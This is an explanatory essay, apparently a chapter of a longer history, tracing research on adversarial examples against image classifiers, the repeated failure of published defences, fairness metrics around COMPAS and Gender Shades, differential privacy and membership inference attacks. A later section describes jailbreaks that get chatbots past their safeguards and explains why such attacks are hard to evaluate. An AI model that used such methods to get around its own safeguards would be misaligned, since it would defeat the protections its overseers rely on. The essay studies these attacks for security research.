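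In general, the score moves by ε·m·n, where ε is the size of each change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score in this example by about 0.015. This is why a classifier can label a grainy photograph correctly and still mislabel one that looks perfect. The argument depends on the weights staying about the same size when pictures get larger. If the weights shrank in proportion to the number of inputs, the effect would not grow.

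A deep network has no single list of weights to read off, but calculus gives the equivalent for any particular picture. Goodfellow and his co-authors called their recipe the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, x' the altered one, y the correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss rises as one number in the picture rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. The method moves every number by ε in whichever direction makes the model more wrong. Ordinary training uses the same calculus to adjust the parameters instead of the picture.

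On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one type of network normally got about 1 percent of the test digits wrong. When the method altered the digits with ε at 0.25, the network got 89.4 percent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. People can still read digits with changes of that size. On ImageNet photographs, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change a large network's answer.

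That success is evidence for the linear explanation but doesn't prove it. Many modern networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its altered version did not fall on the same piece. The network's slope also changed more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The simple version of the theory is therefore wrong, though the effects of many small changes could still add up roughly as it predicts if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews other explanations. An early one was that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets among the possible pictures, but later work found that they fill dense regions. Another is that networks rely on patterns that help to predict the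 label but that a small change can disrupt.

### Training against the worst case

The obvious remedy is to train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Szegedy's group had tried this, but finding each example took a long search. The fast gradient sign method needed only one gradient calculation, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make new examples throughout training and give them the same weight as ordinary digits. Error on the altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size instead left the error between 86 and 91 percent. The improved network still assigned high probability to its wrong answers.

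A model trained against one kind of attack may simply learn to resist that attack. In 2017 a team at MIT therefore began by defining what a robust model would have to achieve. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to a picture, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, L is the loss and E is the average over all pictures. The inner part finds the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer part finds the parameters that minimize this worst-case loss. If the final value is close to zero, allowed changes can rarely fool the model, whichever method the attacker uses.

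Training alternates between the two parts. For each batch, the program changes each picture in several small steps that raise the loss, pulling the picture back whenever it strays outside S. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The inner search might miss the worst change, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry's team restarted the search from 100,000 random points around some of the pictures and kept finding peaks of nearly the same height. This is good evidence, though not proof, that similar searches would not find a much worse change.

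On MNIST, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the trained network classified 98.8 percent of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack the team tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3 percent of ordinary photographs correctly and 45.8 percent under attack. Ordinary training had reached 95.2 percent on unaltered photographs, so training for robustness lowered accuracy on them. It also required bigger networks, since small ones trained this way sometimes assigned every picture to the same class.

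Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory, but they thought secure networks were within reach and publicly invited other researchers to attack theirs.

### The defences that failed

Many other groups proposed defences that seemed to do better. In early 2018, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner checked defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They took every defence that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, except two that came with mathematical guarantees, which left nine.

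Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and his co-authors called obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless or misleading, for example by adding a step that cannot be differentiated or by altering the picture at random. The standard search then failed to find adversarial examples that still existed, and the designers concluded that their models were robust. With modified searches, Athalye's team completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other, reducing the accuracy of several models to zero.

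The remaining two defences used adversarial training. Mądry's method kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with what its designers had reported, and a related method kept 15 percent. The study is unusually informative because it used a fixed rule to select papers and covered every paper of one type accepted in one year.

Researchers responded by testing defences more carefully. An adaptive attack is designed to break a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that almost no defence papers included such an attack in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to see whether more careful testing had led to better defences.

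All thirteen defences failed, and in most cases accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended model. Tramèr and his co-authors had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they settled on the list beforehand and reported every result. Their attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than those used in the original papers. The designers of twelve of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

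Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both studies, had expected to find clear progress. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), he gives three reasons why broken defences kept getting through peer review. Testing a defence properly is hard. Each of the latest big conferences had received between fifty and a hundred defence papers, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them. And someone who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, since nobody would publish the negative result. He adds that reviewers tended to reject papers that made modest claims about limited attackers, which rewarded sweeping claims.

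Standards were also very low compared with the rest of computer security. In slides for a talk, Carlini (2019) used a comparison he credited to the computer scientist David Evans. Cryptographers aim for systems in which an attack succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and they consider a system broken if that probability doubles. In machine learning, people called a defence good if it stopped about half of all attacks and broken if it stopped none.

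### Why so many papers?

In August 2019, Carlini counted over 1,000 papers on the subject and said that more than one new paper appeared every day (*Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2019). In a talk the same week, he put the number that proposed defences at several hundred (*Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, 2019). His public list of adversarial-example papers had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. That is between five and six papers a day over the six years after the first count. The list is unfiltered, so it measures activity, not quality. Machine learning as a whole was also growing quickly over the same period.

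Research on adversarial examples grew fast in large part because the experiments came to need little time or computing power. Before 2014, making adversarial examples was slow enough to discourage large studies. Afterwards, a student could download MNIST or CIFAR-10, train a small network and attack it on a single computer. Shared software soon made this even easier. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a package that runs the fast gradient sign method with a single command.

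Researchers also had a clear score to compete on, the percentage of pictures that a model still got right when an attacker could change each pixel by at most ε. Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues take the number of papers as a sign of how much measurable rules encourage follow-up work. But the score depends on the worst change an attacker could make. Finding that change exactly is computationally intractable in general, so a defence can look strong because it was tested against a weak attack. This probably added to the growth, because one group could publish a defence and another could publish a stronger attack, leaving the original problem open for a third.

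The existence of a security research community is a less convincing explanation for the growth. Security researchers had studied hostile inputs for about a decade before 2013, especially spammers' tricks for getting past filters. But Gilmer and his co-authors found that most of the new defence papers had little connection to this work, and Carlini observed that people from machine learning found it hard to think like an attacker. Security specialists seem to have contributed many of the best attacks and much of the pressure for better testing, while machine learning researchers wrote most of the defences.

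Self-driving cars helped researchers present the subject as urgent, but demand from industry can't account for thousands of papers. Mądry's team mentioned the cars on the first page of its paper. Krakovna (2017), in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, reported that altered pictures could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, and worried that a car might fail to recognise a pedestrian. Yet the defence papers rarely discussed any real-world case at length, and Gilmer and his co-authors knew of none that had used the standard rules to secure an actual system. Companies were not pressing for solutions either. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but lacked tools to deal with them, and respondents found the topic "futuristic".

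Most of the growth therefore came from within machine learning, for reasons that had little to do with the campaign to make AI safety respectable. Some people connected adversarial examples to long-term safety, as Goodfellow did at the Aligned AI workshop in 2017, but there is little sign that researchers left long-term safety to work on image classifiers. The two subjects mostly grew side by side, and the word "safety" later came to cover both.

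### Would a real attacker bother?

The most detailed criticism came from inside the field. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, looked for a real product that someone might attack and where the attack would work only if the change to the input were invisible. They could not find one.

The usual example was a stop sign with tiny alterations that a self-driving car would misread. But someone who wanted to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over. Real attackers seldom limit themselves to small changes. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture heavily to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers make their images from scratch, so there is no original to compare them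 with.

The mathematical limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes most of the pixel values and can count as a very large alteration. Gilmer and his co-authors showed how narrow the protection was by testing Mądry's robust MNIST network on images in which they had altered only the background. They changed it as much as they liked while leaving each digit easy to read, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. Mądry's team had never claimed that the network could withstand such changes, but an attacker could still make them.

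Defences against adversarial examples could even make a system less secure. An attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong, and many defences made models get more of them wrong. On CIFAR-10, Mądry's training method raised the error on unaltered pictures from about 5 to about 13 percent.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this last point, and the paper includes his dissent. He thought the error rate on ordinary test pictures was the wrong measure, because an attacker cares about mistakes that are easy to find, happen every time and work against many models. Adversarial examples have all these properties, however rare they are among possible pictures. The right trade-off depends on how often attackers turn up. In one comparison he used, a particular defended model was better only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

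Other replies applied even without attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to good testing by Carlini, Mądry, Goodfellow and others, points out that a model can beat people on ordinary pictures yet do no better than random guessing when those pictures are slightly changed. Such a model must make decisions very differently from a person, so robustness can measure progress that ordinary accuracy misses.

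Gilmer and his co-authors said they did not object to research of that kind. Their criticism is convincing against papers that used stop signs to justify defences against invisible changes, which were a large part of the literature. It is much less convincing against work on how networks learn. But the hope behind the toy problem had not been realised by 2018. The best solutions were trained directly on the score and seemed to give little protection against other kinds of change.

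### Harder problems in 2025 and 2026

The toy problem is still largely unsolved. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, add in *Position* (2025) that researchers still do not fully understand why the weakness exists. The paper first appeared in February 2025, with a revised version at ICML in 2026. It argues that as the field has moved from image classifiers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, its problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

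Researchers could agree that an attack on an image classifier succeeded if it kept changes to the image within a fixed limit and made the model give the wrong label. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a jailbreak, an input that gets it to produce harmful material despite its safeguards. But "harmful" has no formal definition, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Gradients are also less useful, because text consists of separate words and cannot change by tiny amounts. People still found better attacks by hand than automatic methods did, so researchers could not trust a standard search to come close to the worst case.

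This makes evaluation less reliable. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model also makes mistakes. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat an experiment on the same system.

One objection Rando and colleagues consider is that the field has finally moved from a toy problem to real attackers, which is roughly what Gilmer's group had asked for. They accept that the toy problem was only a simplified stand-in, but in moving on from it researchers lost the clear score that had let them compare results. Another objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of typical attacks, but that most models still fail against the best ones, and that a rare failure matters more as models become more capable. Companies also combine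 several safeguards around a model and keep some of the details secret, which protects users but makes it hard for outsiders to find out how strong the protection is.

Their case rests on a discussion of six research areas, not on a measurement of progress, and two of the main authors have spent years breaking other people's defences, which may make them quicker than most to see failure. Still, the history of image classifiers supports their warning about weak tests. They argue that if a decade of work could not solve a problem with fixed rules and an exact score, there is little hope of solving one without them. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the weakness return to small, precisely defined problems, and that those who want to protect real systems demonstrate attacks that could do clear and immediate harm.

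## How did fairness and privacy become research fields of their own?

Fairness, in machine learning, is the study of whether a system's decisions or errors fall unequally on different groups, and how to correct this. Privacy research is the study of how much a computation reveals about the people whose data it uses. Both fields grew alongside AI safety in the 2010s, but mostly for separate reasons. Fairness research grew because of discrimination law, investigative journalism and several embarrassing failures by technology companies. Privacy research was older and came out of cryptography and statistics. Companies supported it because they wanted to keep using personal data without exposing their customers. Other people soon began to call work in both fields AI safety, though the researchers themselves rarely did.

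### From FAT/ML to FAccT

On 12 December 2014, three weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held a one-day workshop at NIPS on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). The immediate prompt was a 90-day White House review of big data, which President Obama had ordered at the start of the year. The reviewers warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody meant them to, and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. In response, the organisers asked in the workshop's abstract, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, what a meaningful formal definition of fairness would be and how a classifier could stay accurate without discriminating.

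The data scientist Cathy O'Neil sat on the closing panel. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a report on her blog mathbabe, she recalls that when she left her job in 2011 to study such questions, she knew of nobody else working on them. Now lawyers, computer scientists and policy specialists were meeting to discuss their work. Michael Tschantz described experiments that he and Anupam Datta had run with fake web users who differed only in gender. Google showed the "men" far more adverts for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000, though it was unclear whether Google or the advertisers were responsible.

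Another talk addressed a problem that would occupy the field for years. An employer who sorts job applications by computer can delete race from the data and still discriminate, because other details, such as a postcode, partly reveal it. Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues proposed ranking applicants within each group and comparing only their percentiles, so that a woman in the top tenth of women counts the same as a man in the top tenth of men. O'Neil pointed out that this is essentially affirmative action. She supported it, but many people do not, and mathematics could not settle the disagreement.

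FAT/ML held its fifth workshop in Stockholm in July 2018. By then it had led to a conference, FAT\*, whose asterisk stood for the various workshops it brought together. FAT\* (2018) announced 17 papers and more than 450 participants for its first meeting, at New York University's law school that February. FAT\*'s *The 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, a later call for papers, gives an acceptance rate of 25 percent for the first two conferences, so there were probably about 70 submissions in 2018. The keynote speakers were a law professor and Latanya Sweeney, who directed a privacy laboratory at Harvard. A case study of a program that helps screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, won a prize. The funders included Google, Facebook and the MacArthur Foundation. The conference took its present name, FAccT, in 2020.

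### COMPAS

The field's best-known problem came from journalists. COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, based partly on their answers to a questionnaire. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and compared them with what the defendants did next.

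In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction that someone would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They had enough data for 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had scored as higher risk | 44.8% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
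| Miss rate: share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS had scored as low risk | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| Precision: share of those with a higher-risk score who did reoffend | 63.0% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59.1% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica stressed the top two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a higher-risk score, and COMPAS more often underestimated the risk of white defendants who did reoffend. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe reanalysed the same data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias outright. It relied on the third row, where a higher-risk score meant much the same thing for both races, since about six in ten defendants with such a score reoffended in each group.

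ProPublica had also made a mistake with its data. It applied the two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, so it kept too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, which lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The correction also changes precision but hardly changes the false positive and miss rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains. A more serious limitation is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the data will overstate how much more often Black people reoffend.

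### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things, and within months two groups of researchers had shown that no better program could have satisfied both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict from a short equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and a score has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups.

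In the group with the higher base rate, 500 people will reoffend and the score flags 400 of them. Because the score's precision is 0.8, those 400 are 80 percent of everyone flagged. The score therefore also flags 100 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20 percent. In the other group, 200 people will reoffend and the score flags 160 of them. It also flags 40 of the 800 who will not, a false positive rate of 5 percent. Someone who will not reoffend is thus four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second, although the score has the same precision in both.

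Flagging 120 more people in the second group who will not reoffend would equalise the false positive rates. The label would then be right for only half of the people flagged in that group, against 80 percent in the first, and a judge who knew this would have good reason to give it less weight for the second group. In Broward County the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so a label that was equally precise for both groups had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

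Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that work as probabilities. They required calibration within each group, meaning, for example, that 70 percent of the people in the group with a score of 0.7 reoffend. They also required people who will reoffend to have the same average score across groups, and likewise for people who will not.

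Simple algebra shows why these conditions conflict. Let x be the average score of people who will reoffend and y the average score of people who will not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p·x + (1 − p)·y. A group with a base rate of 0.5 gives x + y = 1, and a group with a base rate of 0.2 gives x + 4y = 1. Both equations hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, so the score must predict perfectly who will reoffend. If the base rates were equal, there would be only one equation, and many imperfect scores would satisfy it.

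Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only exceptions. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the situation is close to one of these exceptions. The proof applies whether a computer makes the predictions or a judge estimates risks by instinct.

The theorem does not settle which condition to give up. Without calibration, the same score means different things for different groups, and officials who know this have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. Equal error rates matter to the people harmed by the errors. Chouldechova considered a simple policy under which a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence. If it added a year, then with ProPublica's figures Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months longer on average than their white counterparts.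 She stressed that fairness is a social and ethical concept and that the effect of a score depends on how people use it. The argument about false positives is very different when a high score leads to extra help instead of extra punishment.

COMPAS gave fairness researchers a free dataset and a clear mathematical problem, roughly as MNIST had for adversarial examples, but with an obvious public interest. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined 224 papers from the first four conferences. Of the 75 that used an existing dataset, about one in six used COMPAS. Fairness was a topic in 69 percent of all the papers, mostly in the sense of unequal outcomes between groups. Some members of the community thought the focus on mathematical definitions drew attention away from who should regulate these systems, and Laufer and colleagues found little work on regulation or enforcement.

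### Crawford's keynote and "Gender Shades"

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, made a related criticism to a much larger audience in a keynote at the December 2017 NIPS conference, which drew nearly 8,000 people. According to WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*, she urged researchers to look for the harms their work might cause, intended or not. Her examples included Google's photo software labelling Black people as gorillas, a failure that Amodei had explained a year earlier as distributional shift.

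Crawford's main argument concerned the word "bias", which statisticians use for a systematic error in an estimate or sample that a better method can correct. Gizmodo reported that she wanted researchers to consider another kind of bias, a system's unequal effects on different people, which she divided into allocative and representational harms. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a mortgage. A representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a group's low standing, even if no one loses a loan or a job.

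According to Packt Hub's summary, Crawford said researchers had concentrated on allocation because it happens at a particular moment and is easy to count. Representation shapes attitudes over a long time and is hard to express in a formula, but she considered it the root of the other harms. One of her examples was a study of word embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers according to how people use them. When researchers used a popular set of embeddings to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the answer was "homemaker". The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to this example, because it involves no decision that could be a false positive. Crawford's claim that representation is the root of the other harms is harder to assess, because it is about society and an experiment on software can't settle it.

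Meanwhile, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft had tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and presented the results at the first FAT\* conference. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined the photographs that researchers used to measure accuracy. In one standard collection, IJB-A, 79.6 percent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 percent were women with darker skin. A program could fail badly on those women and still get an excellent overall score, because misclassifying 34.7 percent of them, for example, would add only about 1.5 percentage points to its total error.

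They therefore built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because they had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point medical scale. About 21 percent of the people in the collection were women with darker skin.

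Buolamwini and Gebru tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were highest for women with darker skin, at up to 34.7 percent, while no system misclassified more than 0.8 percent of men with lighter skin. The portraits were well lit and most people faced the camera, so poor photographs can't fully explain the errors. The products recognised only two genders. Guessing gender is also a different task from identifying someone, so the figures don't measure how often police software would pick out the wrong suspect. But the result was easy to understand, which made it hard for the companies to dismiss.

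### A definition of privacy

Privacy researchers had started from the discovery that deleting names doesn't make data anonymous. In the 1990s Sweeney, who later spoke at the first FAT\* conference, found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a dataset without names by matching date of birth, sex and postcode against the electoral roll. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from about half a million unnamed customers. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew roughly when a customer had rated a few films could often find the rest of that customer's ratings.

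Removing more details would not solve the problem in general, because nobody can predict what an attacker already knows. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a definition, now called differential privacy, that avoids the need to guess. A randomised computation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

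Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times more likely. If ε is 0.1, that is a factor of about 1.1, so someone who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether a particular person's data was included.

Survey researchers had used a method with this property since the 1960s. Suppose an interviewer wants to know how many people have taken an illegal drug. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A user therefore answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and a non-user with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" is only weak evidence that someone has taken the drug, because many non-users also give that answer.

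The interviewer can still estimate the total. If 400 out of 1,000 people answer "yes" and the true share is t, then 0.4 = 3/4 × t + 1/4 × (1 − t), which gives t = 0.3. The coin tosses add noise, so in this example the interviewer needs between four and five times as many people as in an ordinary survey for an equally precise estimate.

Repetition weakens the protection. If the interviewer asked the same person ten times, with new coin tosses each time, the ε's would add up to 10 × ln 3 and the ratio could reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The definition also doesn't rule out every harm a study can cause. Suppose a differentially private study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises a smoker's premiums. The study has harmed the smoker without breaching the guarantee, because the insurer would have learned the same thing even if the smoker hadn't taken part.

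Companies found the definition useful. Google used a version of randomised response to collect statistics from its Chrome browser in 2014, and Apple announced similar plans for its phones in 2016. Both could study what their users did without storing each person's true answers.

### Training a network without memorising people

A neural network can also reveal personal data, because training fits its parameters to individual records. In the summer of 2016, Martín Abadi and six colleagues, mostly at Google, published a way to train neural networks with differential privacy. One of them was Ian Goodfellow, who had done much to start research on adversarial examples.

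In ordinary training, each record shifts the parameters along its gradient, and an unusual record can have a very large gradient. Abadi's team limited each record's influence and then hid what was left:

θ ← θ − η × (1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, B for the number of records in a batch and gᵢ for the gradient from record i. The program shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C, which researchers call clipping. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. The program then adds random noise in proportion to C. Since no record can shift the sum by more than C, noise of about that size makes it difficult to tell whether a given record was included. When the gradients from hundreds of records point in the same direction, their sum still stands out from the noise, so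 the network can learn what those records have in common.

Training takes thousands of steps, and every step uses up some privacy. Adding up the ε's would have given a total too large to be useful, so the team found a tighter bound on it. Their guarantee also added a small probability δ, set at 1 in 100,000, to the right-hand side of the definition. On the MNIST digits, a private network reached 97 percent accuracy with ε = 8 and 95 percent with ε = 2, compared with about 98 percent for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points, to 73 percent with ε = 8.

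Those were good results for the time, but an ε of 8 is a weak guarantee, since it allows a result to be almost 3,000 times as likely with a person's data as without it. Privacy also turned out to conflict with fairness. Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov reported in 2019 that private training lowered accuracy most for groups with few examples in the data. Clipping reduces the influence of unusual records, and a network needs those records to learn about people who are rare in its training data. In one of their tests, a privately trained gender classifier became much less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, the same kind of gap that Buolamwini and Gebru had found in commercial products.

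### What an attacker can find out

Reza Shokri and three colleagues showed in 2017 why this protection might be necessary by demonstrating membership inference attacks, which try to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals that they have it.

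Shokri's team assumed that the attacker could only send records to the model and read the probabilities it returned. The attacker first trains several imitation models on similar data, keeping track of which records went into each. The attacker then trains another program to tell from an imitation model's output whether a record was in its training data, and uses that program on the real model. This works because models are often more confident about records they were trained on. On shopping records, where guessing would have been right half the time, the attack had a typical accuracy of 94 percent against a model trained by Google's online service and 74 percent against one trained by Amazon's.

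Differential privacy limits how accurate such attacks can be. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the data, an attacker can guess correctly with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), ignoring the small δ. That limit is 75 percent when ε is ln 3, about 88 percent when ε is 2, and 99.97 percent when ε is 8. Real attacks are usually much less accurate than the limit allows, so training with a large ε can help in practice even though the proof guarantees very little.

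The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave this research a commercial purpose. It took effect on 25 May 2018, two months after newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Regulators could now fine a company up to 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and people could demand that companies erase their data. The law does not cover truly anonymous information, so whether it applied to a trained model depended on whether the model counted as anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, decided that the answer varies from model to model and listed membership inference among the attacks that developers should test for.

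The field existed before the GDPR, since researchers had already worked out the definition, the training method and the attack, but the law made companies more willing to pay for the work. The Cambridge Analytica scandal probably helped more by making people angry about privacy than by revealing a technical problem. An app had collected the data through Facebook, and adding noise to a neural network would not have prevented that.

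### Separate fields, and how they stand now

Fairness research drew on many subjects. Laufer and colleagues classified 61 percent of the FAT\* and FAccT papers as science and engineering and 30 percent as humanities, social sciences or arts, with law at 10 percent. Privacy research remained more technical. In *Ethics and privacy of artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021) collected 4,375 publications on AI ethics, whose number rose suddenly after 2016. They left "privacy" out of their search because they expected it to bring in too many technical papers on computer security and similar subjects that had no ethical content. Privacy and security also formed a cluster separate from fairness when Laufer and colleagues mapped which papers cited one another. The most cited work in that cluster was a paper of Dwork's. Dwork worked in both fields and also helped to define fairness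 as treating similar people similarly.

There is little sign that either group thought of itself as part of AI safety. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes AI safety and fair machine learning as overlapping fields that rarely engage with each other. In this account, safety researchers worried about extinction and tried to forecast what future systems would do, while fairness researchers worried about inequality and studied systems already in use. One of the five authors worked at a Berkeley centre for AI safety, so the account comes partly from inside that field.

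Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 people connected with FAccT and asked which further values the conference should address. The answers included both safety and privacy, which suggests that most participants did not think they were already working on them. Only 60 people returned the questionnaire and 36 answered that question, so it is weak evidence of how widespread this view was. But it fits with where people published, since fairness researchers had their own conference, privacy researchers had the security and cryptography conferences, and neither group needed the safety workshops.

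Fairness research is still growing. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 submissions, up from 812 in 2025, and accepted 325 of them, about 19 times as many papers as in 2018. The number of reviewers did not keep up with submissions. The largest group of accepted papers, 115, is about how to evaluate AI systems, while only 32 are mainly about building or deploying them. The organisers now describe the conference's subject as "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing", but none of its six focus areas is named after safety or privacy.

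Privacy researchers have better tools than they had in 2016, but their problem has become harder. Carlini and others showed in 2020 that a language model could repeat names and telephone numbers from its training text word for word, and companies have since trained much larger models on much more text. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch by clipping gradients and adding noise, with an ε of 2. Google reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee applies to each passage of about a thousand words or word fragments, not to each person, so someone whose details appear in many passages is less protected than someone whose details appear in only one.

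## How did job losses come to be counted among the risks of AI?

Technological unemployment means job losses caused by machines taking over tasks. People worried about it long before AI, and English weavers smashed looms over it in the early 1800s. It became one of the accepted risks of AI after two Oxford researchers estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, and the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference devoted a session to the economy in January 2015. Economists did most of the research that followed, so the topic probably drew very few people away from technical safety.

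### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a programmer can write rules for. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Frey and the machine learning researcher Osborne argued that this was out of date, because programs could now learn non-routine tasks such as driving from large amounts of data. They expected people to keep an advantage for another decade or two in handling objects in cluttered places, thinking originally and dealing with other people.

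Frey and Osborne took descriptions of 702 occupations, covering about 138 million jobs, from O\*NET, a US government database. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most sure about, giving a 1 if computers could do every task in the job, assuming enough data, and a 0 if not.

A classifier then extended these judgements to the rest. O\*NET scores each occupation on the abilities it requires, and Frey and Osborne picked nine scores that matched the areas where they thought people had an advantage, among them finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. From the 70 labelled occupations, the classifier learned how the nine scores went together with the labels. It gave each of the 702 occupations a number f, which was higher the more the occupation resembled those labelled 1, and turned it into a probability:

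P = 1/(1 + e^−f)

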